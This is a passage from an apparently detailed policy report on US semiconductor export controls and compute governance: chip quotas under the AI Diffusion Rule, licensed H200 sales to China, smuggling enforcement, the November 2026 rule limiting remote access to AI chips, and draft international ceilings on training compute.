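| One buyer's small orders, per calendar year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
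| One country whose government had given the US assurances | up to 1,580 | 100,000 |
| An approved national operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The country quota was a single total for 2025 through 2027. A country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 unless its buyers qualified in some other way.

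Small orders needed no license and did not count against the country's quota. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the overwhelming majority of chip orders in this category, especially those from universities and medical institutions. The buyer had to sign a statement that it was within its yearly limit, and the seller had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. Because the limit applied to the ultimate parent company, BIS could enforce it only if it knew who owned each buyer. These orders could still be large by the standards of AI training, since 1,700 H100s running at 40 percent of peak could reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 170 days.

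Large cloud companies from the allied group could apply for approval to build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. An approved company could place up to 25 percent of its AI computing power in countries outside the allied group, and up to 7 percent in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. For example, an approved company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia and up to 250,000 in all quota countries combined.

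These chips did not count against the host country's quota, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The chips of approved national operators, which could be companies from almost any country not under an embargo, did not count either. In practice, the rule therefore limited who held the chips in a country more than how many chips the country had. Malaysia, for example, could have had several times 50,000 chips on its territory, as long as approved companies owned most of them.

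Approved operators also had to accept limits on how the chips were used. They needed permission to train a model with more than 10^26 operations outside the allied group, and they could not let anyone use the chips for military intelligence work for China or for abusive surveillance. They had to meet strict security standards, stop depending on Chinese AI chips and advanced network equipment, and report their chips to BIS twice a year. National operators also had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country, for instance by measuring the signal delay to nearby secure servers.

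### Arguments over rationing, and the end of the rule

Harithas (2025) gives two reasons for the quotas in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. US officials could not watch every data center, so they wanted fewer spare chips that might reach China. They also wanted to keep the quota countries at least a generation behind the most advanced models, which the rule put at 10^26 training operations.

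The quotas alone could not have guaranteed the second aim, because a developer that gathered a country's 50,000 H100s into one cluster could have performed 10^26 operations in about two months. The conditions on approved operators were meant to prevent that kind of training, but they did not apply to every licensed buyer.

Harithas warned that the quotas would allow fewer chips as chips improved. The allocation of 50,000 H100s was equal to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, or 13,200 of the later GB300s. These counts overstate the problem a little, because the smaller number of faster chips would do the same amount of work. But developers in the United States and allied countries would have kept adding computing power while the quota stayed fixed. BIS planned to review the quotas annually and set none for the years after 2027, so it would probably have had to keep raising them, as it had raised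 the supercomputer thresholds.

MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported on the day of the announcement that industry executives said the rule would derail progress in AI and stifle American innovation. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were in the quota group despite their strong support for US security policy, and Harithas expected them to resent it bitterly. Malaysia, which had been on track to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026, had more to lose commercially.

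One reply was that the quotas would affect few countries, since more than 75 percent of AI data center capacity was already in the United States and the allied group. Harithas thought this overlooked the political damage of telling other countries they were not allowed to try. Some of them might cooperate on a modest set of AI technologies outside American control. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (internal numbers) of advanced models but exempted published weights. This gave developers in quota countries a reason to prefer open models, where Chinese companies were strong.

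None of these predictions was tested. Exporters did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, and shortly before that date BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS promised a replacement, which took a year and a half to arrive. In the meantime, the unenforced rule remained in the regulations alongside the older controls on China. National Law Review (2026) faults BIS for discarding the rule before it had a replacement.

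BIS formally removed the rule on November 19, 2026, as part of its new controls on remote access. The removal also ended the exception for small orders, the approvals for data center operators and the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In place of the worldwide license requirement and its quotas, BIS added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain US-related or preapproved parties. Poland no longer had a quota, and Malaysian buyers had to wait for officials to decide each case.

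### H200s for China

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 calculates as fast as an H100, and its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times that of the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit the 2023 export limits.

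The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15 and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X only just qualified, with a TPP of 20,919.

The main limit on quantity capped a seller's shipments to China and Macau at half of its US shipments of the same product. This cap would rise as American customers bought more H200s and stop rising when they moved on to newer chips. It would apply to all Chinese buyers together, so one company could take a large share if BIS approved. The exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay any American order or use factory capacity needed for chips bound for American users.

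An independent American laboratory had to test, in the United States, a sample from every shipment. It checked the chips' speed, memory and connections against the license application, which made it harder to ship a faster chip as an H200. The test could not show how the buyer would use the chips.

The testing requirement also brought the chips into the United States, where the government could collect its payment. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that a presidential proclamation imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips, while sales to China directly from other countries still faced a presumption of denial. A seller to China therefore had to import the chips, pay the duty, have them tested and export them again.

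The remaining conditions excluded military users and uses and required the buyer to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. The application had to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. BIS said it would routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate. It expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork.

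Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau press release that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia had long made a similar argument, that shutting American chip makers out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

### Approved, shipped and stuck in Hong Kong

Licensing records are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the figures for these chips. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026 and the Commerce Department had approved 879,000. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four were on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

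Even if all the approved chips were H200s, the slower of the two models, they would have had a combined TPP of about 13.9 billion. That is more than 17 times what the Diffusion Rule would have let a country like Poland buy under its basic quota over three years. To stay within the 50 percent ceiling, the sellers would have needed to ship about 1.76 million of the same products to American users.

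Few of the approved chips reached their buyers. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none had arrived by May, and that Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Beijing was restricting imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

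Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. At $25,000 each, the price implied by Harithas's estimate for H100s, that would be about 96,000 chips. At the same price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $15 billion. So unless the Reuters figure is too high, Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of them as sales.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips and did not include them in its forecasts. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive days earlier, and he returned on November 23. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators. The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) repeats the view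 of Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia's decision. Huang's resignation may explain the timing, but China's import policy seems to have limited sales more than the American quota did.

### The AI Overwatch Act

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese customers, but Nvidia and the White House had it removed from the annual defense bill. The January rule's certificate about American orders served a similar purpose, though BIS could change it without asking Congress.

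Banks's next attempt was the AI Overwatch Act. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* compares it to the rules for arms sales, because Congress could block licenses for countries such as China. The act would also ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came after the H200's. Eastland reported on December 4, 2026, that the ban would last at least 18 months, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), published three days earlier, called the ban in the updated version permanent. Neither account mentions an outright ban on H200 sales, so a quota on H200s could continue under the act, subject to review by Congress.

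The act is in the same defense package as the Chip Security Act, and negotiators had not released the final text by December 4. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group estimated up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. Eastland judged that Senator Tim Scott's approval, given the same day as that estimate, greatly improved the odds. Trump had also repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, which makes a veto over that part of the bill less likely.

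### Smuggling and the agency that has to stop it

A quota counts only the chips that sellers declare. Transformer cites a 2025 Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China through Southeast Asian ports in three months. At $25,000 each, that would be about 40,000 chips, not far short of a country's three-year quota under the Diffusion Rule. The true number was probably lower, because buyers tend to pay more for smuggled chips and some of the money would have gone on servers.

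Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that shipments ranged from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time. Most smugglers used a shell company or distributor in a third country, as in the Malaysian case that CNAS described, and the shell companies relabeled the chips, sent them on and then disappeared. In May 2026 the office of Senator Mike Rounds cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. These figures cover only discovered cases, so they are a poor guide to the total. Huang used to say there was no evidence of any diversion, but on December 1, 2026, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, he accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

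Prosecutors and regulators have acted slowly. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 in a case reportedly connected to chips sent on to DeepSeek. In the United States, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce took until November 23, 2026, to add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations named on it. Lawmakers criticized the delay, but the department said it had followed proper procedure.

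Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained and its task of suppressing smuggling as almost impossible. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected as a result of their information and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Paying informants from fines would require little new money, but investigators would still have to follow up every credible lead, often in countries where they have no authority.

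A generous quota could reduce smuggling by giving buyers a legal source. But Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Transformer that the newest banned chips would remain far better than anything made in China, so demand for them would continue. A strict quota on third countries instead leaves less surplus for smugglers to buy. The Diffusion Rule might have done this, but its exception for small orders would have left BIS with thousands of possible buyers to keep track of and very little information on each.

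### Lost sales

The restrictions have so far cost Nvidia little compared with its other business. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, reports total revenue of $115.8 billion for the October quarter, so the licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent. Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter without any data center computing revenue from China.

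Restrictions on third countries could cost more. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule might cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, or 10 to 14 percent at the October quarter's rate. Kress said the rule would have no effect on total revenue because customers were already waiting for more chips than Nvidia could supply. Both could be right, because Nvidia can sell restricted buyers' chips to other customers while chips are scarce but would lose those sales once supply catches up with demand. In July, Nvidia had said that a bill to restrict Chinese companies' remote access could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

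Huang argues that, over the long term, keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. The events of 2026 weaken this argument against American quotas, because Beijing was protecting that market itself by holding H200s at the border. But those events do not show what would happen if China lifted its limits.

### Holding chips and using them

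The quotas specified who could hold chips and how many, but put almost no limit on how the chips could be used. If Tencent had received all 150,000 of its approved H200s and run them in one cluster at 40 percent of peak performance, it could have performed 10^26 operations in under three weeks. The January rule would have required Tencent to keep the chips away from military work and to screen outside users, but would not have limited the size of the models it trained for its own business.

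## Limits on rented computing power, 2023–2026

When a company rents AI chips, the data center operator keeps the hardware and can see how much of it each customer is using, so a limit on rented compute requires no sealed enclosure or new chip. In 2023 and 2024, researchers worked out how such limits might operate, and in November 2026 the US government imposed one on data centers around the world.

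### What a provider already measures

A cloud provider's bills already record how many chip-hours each customer has used. A regulator can use those records to enforce a limit and have the provider close the account of any customer who exceeds it. A cloud customer connects over a network and, unlike the owner of a chip with a built-in meter, cannot open the machine to tamper with it. The provider is the weak point because it earns money from the customers it is supposed to restrict.

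A provider can calculate the maximum number of operations a customer could have performed from the hours rented, without looking at the customer's code or data. An H100 performs at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour on 16-bit numbers. Reaching 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, would therefore take at least 2.8 million H100-hours, or about 7 million at the usual 40 percent of peak.

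A provider can calculate only an upper limit from the bill. DeepSeek-V3's training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which are as fast as H100s at the arithmetic used in training. From that, a provider would have concluded that the run used at most 9.9 × 10^24 operations, or twice that if the chips worked on 8-bit numbers. The real figure was about 3.7 × 10^24. An overestimate this large does little harm if the provider only questions the customer, but it would be a poor basis for closing an account.

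### Identity checks, running totals and conditions

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require cloud providers to run know-your-customer checks, which banks use to verify their clients' identities. The checks would apply only above a threshold of compute, which officials would adjust as AI developed so that most customers would never notice the checks. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. In Egan and Heim's view, officials could control the quantity of compute more precisely this way than by restricting chip sales, and could suspend access at any time.

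Heim and several colleagues extended the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Besides keeping records, providers would protect customers' models from theft, verify what large customers were doing, and act against those who broke the rules. Together the two proposals suggest a system like this:

1. Before renting out a large number of chips, the provider establishes who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the compute for.
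2. The provider keeps a running total of the customer's chip-hours and converts it into operations.
3. At a first warning level, it asks the customer what the work is. At a second, it informs the regulator.
4. Above a final level, the customer can continue only after completing certain safety steps, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or securing it against theft.

The provider could wait for the regulator to confirm that the customer had completed the safety steps, so it would not have to judge whether the model was safe. If the chips sat idle during the wait, a customer with 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each would pay $480,000 for each day of delay. The regulator would therefore need to reply quickly or let the customer begin the safety steps well before reaching the limit.

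Running totals also produce many false alarms. A customer that rents 321 H100s all year, for any purpose, accumulates 2.8 million chip-hours. If the regulator set a warning level there, it would get warnings about many translation services and drug companies. The provider could rule out some of them by checking how the chips communicate or how busy they are, and most of the rest by asking the customers.

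None of this restricts a developer that owns its data centers. Google and Meta, for example, train models on their own machines, so another department of the same company would keep the records. A government can still require such companies to report, but it can't rely on a separate business to cut off their computing power.

### The 2023 executive order

The United States adopted a small part of this approach in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who had a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, with fast connections inside a single data center, had to report its location and size.

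The order also directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies report foreign customers who used their services to train large models that might help with cyberattacks. Until the department defined those models more precisely, the order again set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, on a cluster that met the 10^20 standard. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would also have made the companies verify foreign customers' identities.

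The order did not specify a precision, so its standard of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or half as many at 8 bits. Few customers could have rented that many. A developer above the thresholds had to file reports but could keep training. The Commerce Department had not finished its cloud rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Renting what China could not buy

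The revocation left Chinese companies free, or apparently free, to rent chips they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2023 chip controls covered exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as companies there built data centers to serve Chinese customers.

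BIS first tried to discourage renting computing power to Chinese companies based on its purpose. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use. BIS could also add a foreign company that did such training to the Entity List if the model might support those uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Exporters therefore had to guess how a model might be used, until the rule of November 2026 introduced a numerical test instead.

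### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any data center outside the United States that will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The list of about two dozen countries includes China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. Morrison Foerster notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. A European subsidiary of a Shenzhen company counts as Chinese, but a Chinese citizen's startup in Toronto may not, depending on who owns and controls it.

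An exporter needs the license only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, but US export law counts awareness that such use is highly probable as knowledge. The exporter must also obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data center refuses to answer or cannot, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation unless it can resolve the doubt before shipping.

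The license obligation continues after the chips are sold. Suppose a data center in Norway with 2,000 H100s serves only European customers, then a year later rents 800 of the chips to a company whose parent is in Shenzhen. Although the chips don't move, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the change of use as a transfer within Norway, and the operator needs a license for it even if someone else imported the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier that ships without a license must tell the recipient about this requirement, so an operator cannot easily claim not to have known.

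Renting through an intermediary does not avoid the rule. Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation that the rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a company from a listed country, takes part in training them, or provides models to that company. The last condition could be very broad. A developer in Singapore that sells access to its chatbot worldwide probably has some Chinese business customers, and BIS has not made clear whether selling them access would count as providing models.

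Data centers that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, 2026, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, which gives foreign governments some reason to check on their own data centers.

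### What 12,000,000 TPP allows

An H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or five 72-chip racks of the GB200 system, would also exceed it. The 758 H100s would fill 95 servers, and at 700 watts each the chips alone would draw about half a megawatt. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

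At 40 percent of peak, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. A customer that kept them busy could do the following:

| Training run | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 39 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, at 2.788 million chip-hours | 153 days |
| 10^25 operations | 386 days |
| 10^26 operations | 10.6 years |

The threshold would have lengthened DeepSeek-V3's training from two months to five. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s with an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the threshold. A company willing to wait could have trained the same model without a license by renting 758 H800s, which fall just under the threshold. At $2 an hour each, those chips cost $13.3 million a year, which a Chinese internet company could easily afford.

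Because the rule caps speed and not total use, a provider can rent 757 H100s to a Chinese customer for 386 days without a license, but not ten times as many for 39 days. The distinction has some value for BIS because AI developers compete on time, and a model that takes a year to train may be out of date when it is finished. The threshold would seriously hinder training a leading model that needed 10^26 operations, but it does much less to prevent the training of a smaller model for a specific military task.

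The threshold also restricts harmless services. DeepSeek answers users' questions with pairs of units, one of 32 H800s and one of 144, and only four pairs would fit below the threshold. A Chinese company running a popular chatbot for customers in Europe or Brazil could quickly need more, and its provider would then have to apply for a license even though no training was taking place. BIS partly intended this, since it lists running advanced models, as well as training them, among the dangers.

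### Whose use counts together

It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them combined. The rule uses the plural "companies", and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the count as the access that covered companies receive at a data center. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as compute provided to a single company, and recommends tracking each customer group against the threshold. A provider that rented 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese startups would need a license if their access were counted together, but not if each startup were counted separately.

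The answer also affects the cost of compliance. If each company has its own allowance, a provider can concentrate on customers that rent hundreds of chips, plus any smaller ones that share a parent. If the allowances are combined, it has to know who owns every customer, however small. For a provider with 5,000 customers, checks that took two hours each would occupy five people for a year. If only 50 customers were large enough to need checking, the work would take one person less than three weeks.

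Computing power used at "linked data centers" is counted together, whether the link is physical or digital, so a provider cannot split one Chinese customer's cluster among three buildings and count each separately. But large cloud companies connect most of their sites to some degree, and Morrison Foerster suggests they consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest.

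BIS added a second test by reinterpreting its 2023 control on exports "for an entity". It now says that this control always covered a Chinese company that was the main remote user of a data center, with more than 50 percent of the total compute. In a data center with fewer than about 1,516 H100s, a Chinese customer passes 50 percent before it reaches the new threshold of about 758 H100s. In one with 200 chips, for instance, using 101 would be enough. In a data center with 10,000 chips, the new threshold applies first, once covered companies use 7.6 percent.

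### Checking a recommender system

Only one provision of the rule limits what compute may be used for. A provider may supply any amount of compute, without a license, to a covered company that uses it only for a commercial recommender system. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and it may not generate new text, images, audio, video or software. To use the exception, the provider must tell BIS who the customer is, how much compute it gets and what checks the provider has made.

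Because the exception has no upper limit, a customer could conceal a large amount of computing with a false declaration. A customer that used 10,000 H100s for recommendations 90% of the time could still perform 10^25 operations in about 290 days with the remaining 10%.

Researchers have not yet tested workload classifiers on recommenders. Older recommenders might be easier to recognize because they spend much of their time looking up entries in very large tables of users and products. Some newer recommenders use the transformer, the same design as language models, and would probably look more like language models from outside.

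A provider has other ways to check. It could give the customer a cluster with no connection to the customer's other projects and allow only software that an engineer had reviewed. It could also compare the compute with the size of the business, since a shop with a million users should not need as many chips as one with a billion. Monitoring the data that leaves the cluster would help, because lists of recommended items are small and a trained language model's parameters would be a large and unusual transfer. This would not be conclusive, because the customer could transfer the model gradually or keep it in the cluster.

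The provider would have the best evidence if it supplied the recommender software and let customers add only their data. It would then control the software, as IBM does with its specialty processors. But a large internet company's recommender and its records of what users watch and buy are among its main commercial secrets, and few companies would hand both to a provider that might also work for their competitors.

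Demand for recommendations varies during the day, and a company would normally use its spare chips at night for something else. Because the exception requires the chips to be used "exclusively" for recommendations, the company must instead leave them idle or find more recommender work for them.

Existing providers also cannot be sure that the exception is available to them. Katten points out that the rule's introduction contradicts the exception by giving operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a license. It advises checking with BIS before relying on the exception.

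### Finding the real customer

Banks routinely check customers' identities, and a cloud provider can buy much of the same information from the companies that supply banks. Complying with the rule is harder because it covers control as well as ownership, at every layer between the customer and its ultimate parent. BIS says it wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. A holding company in a jurisdiction with secret ownership registers can hide its owners even from a provider that searches honestly, and shell companies of this kind have already deceived exporters of physical chips.

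Chip sellers have the same problem with their customers' customers. A server maker that supplies a data center in Thailand must gather information about the data center's customers, whom it has never dealt with. Katten recommends that data centers use contracts that ban covered use and resale and allow them to audit customers and suspend accounts. It also recommends that lenders who finance data centers make similar checks. Large cloud companies can spread this work over many customers. A small provider may find it cheaper to turn away anyone with a Chinese connection, the kind of over-compliance that one commenter predicted for the 2022 chip controls.

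When Congress considered similar restrictions, the technology industry expected higher compliance costs and raised privacy concerns, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). Proving that a cluster runs only a recommender system could reveal much more about a customer's work than identity and ownership checks, which reveal little.

### Use that no single provider can see

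Each provider knows only its own customers. If a company rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers, it has about as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, but each provider sees a customer below the threshold. The three groups would have no fast links between them, so the company could not simply run them as one cluster. It could train with methods that need little communication, losing some efficiency, or give each group a different job. Using the three sites for a single training run might make them "linked data centers", but the providers would have no easy way of knowing.

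The reports to government that Egan and Heim propose would help identify a customer that stays below the threshold at every provider, because an official could add up the figures from all of them. The November rule does not create a general register of these figures. BIS receives license applications, reports on recommender systems, and monthly reports on chips that go to American companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but none of these filings covers a customer that splits its use in this way.

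The rule does not cover some other sources of compute. Developers can use chips inside China, whether smuggled, licensed or made by Huawei, without a foreign provider. A data center in a third country that uses only Chinese chips would not depend on US exports, although BIS has warned that using some of those chips may violate its rules.

The rule also omits data centers in the United States because, as National Law Review explains, it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering a requirement that would apply to 758 in Malaysia. American officials can investigate a provider far more easily in Virginia than in Malaysia, but the rule sets no threshold for them to enforce on domestic providers.

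### BIS's authority over a service

For years BIS told companies that export controls do not apply to providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The November rule narrows that position, although the law has not changed. BIS argues that it is still regulating chips. Export law covers a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, and a data center that starts serving a Chinese company has arguably changed how it uses its chips. The argument is stronger for chips that BIS has not yet allowed to leave the United States, since it can refuse an export because of what the buyer plans to do.

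BIS's legal position is weakest on data centers that were serving Chinese customers before the rule and have changed nothing since. WilmerHale notes that the rule requires these operators to get a license within 90 days but does not identify the prohibition the license would lift. Even so, an operator that wants new Nvidia chips may decide that challenging the rule, even successfully, is not worth the risk of losing its supply.

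BIS's claims about the past are also disputed. It says that the 2023 control always covered a data center's main remote user, which implies that some companies have been breaking the law for three years, and it invites them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. A company that relied on the advice published in 2009 and 2014 would have a reasonable defense, but it might be reluctant to use that defense against BIS, which decides its license applications.

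Congress had been considering a clearer legal basis in the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the exports and transfers that BIS may already license and penalize. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate. Because the new bill would regulate remote access directly, it could presumably also cover data centers in the United States.

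A court might take the bill's history as evidence that the law did not already cover cloud services. The bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". WilmerHale reports that BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, which suggests that BIS once doubted its own authority. BIS could answer that it wanted the bill for cases its new rule leaves out, such as chips that never leave the United States.

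The Senate had not passed the bill by the time BIS issued its rule. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the AI Overwatch Act also contains provisions, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers. Passing that act with the defense bill could give BIS firmer authority over new rentals, but would probably not settle whether the rentals of the previous three years had been legal.

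## Fixed ceilings on training, and how long they last

The remote-access rule of November 2026 limits how fast a Chinese company's rented chips can run, so the company can still train a large model by taking longer. A ceiling on training would instead limit the total operations used to train any one model, regardless of who owns the chips or how long the training takes. No government has adopted such a ceiling, but researchers who fear losing control of advanced AI have drafted several, including *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

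### A draft agreement for the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to prevent anyone from building AI that far exceeds people at all mental tasks until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades.

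Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total operations, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors check that the run uses only techniques on an approved list. An international technical body can ask for copies of the model as it trains, and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. The body can also make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

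A lower ceiling of 10^23 operations applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 operations each, and had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall the published weights, but the lower ceiling is meant to prevent large modifications.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the main ceiling below current practice. The draft would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-V3, which they estimate took about 3 × 10^24 operations. They think models trained at the ceiling with 2025 methods are not dangerous, and they left some margin for better methods. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

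The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. For smaller clusters, the size limit replaces metering by restricting how much computation they can do in a given time. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

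### The pause button

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily halt training above a ceiling. It has three parts: limits built into chips, such as operation counters and operating licenses; a register of chips and their users; and controls on exports and production. They say the system is liable to fail if any part is missing.

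They suggest that a panel of experts should revise the ceiling regularly, using tests of general ability. If a new model matched an older one with fewer operations, the panel could lower the ceiling. However, they would not use these tests to decide whether a particular run may go ahead, because the tests could miss dangers nobody had thought of.

The two proposals differ most in what they need at the start. Scher and colleagues rely on inspectors and add hardware controls as they become available. Al Ramiah and colleagues treat limits built into the hardware as essential, but acknowledge that not all of them are ready.

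### Bans and reporting thresholds

Existing laws also set thresholds in training operations, but a developer that crosses one takes on duties and may keep training. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses 10^26 to define which developers must meet its safety and transparency requirements. The last column assumes H100s run at 40 percent of peak speed.

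| Threshold | Operations | Effect | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, monitoring | 10^22 | Inspectors must approve | 7 hours |
| Draft agreement, older models | 10^23 | Further training banned | 3 days |
| Draft agreement, new models | 10^24 | Training banned | 29 days |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra duties | 290 days |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Extra duties | 7.9 years |

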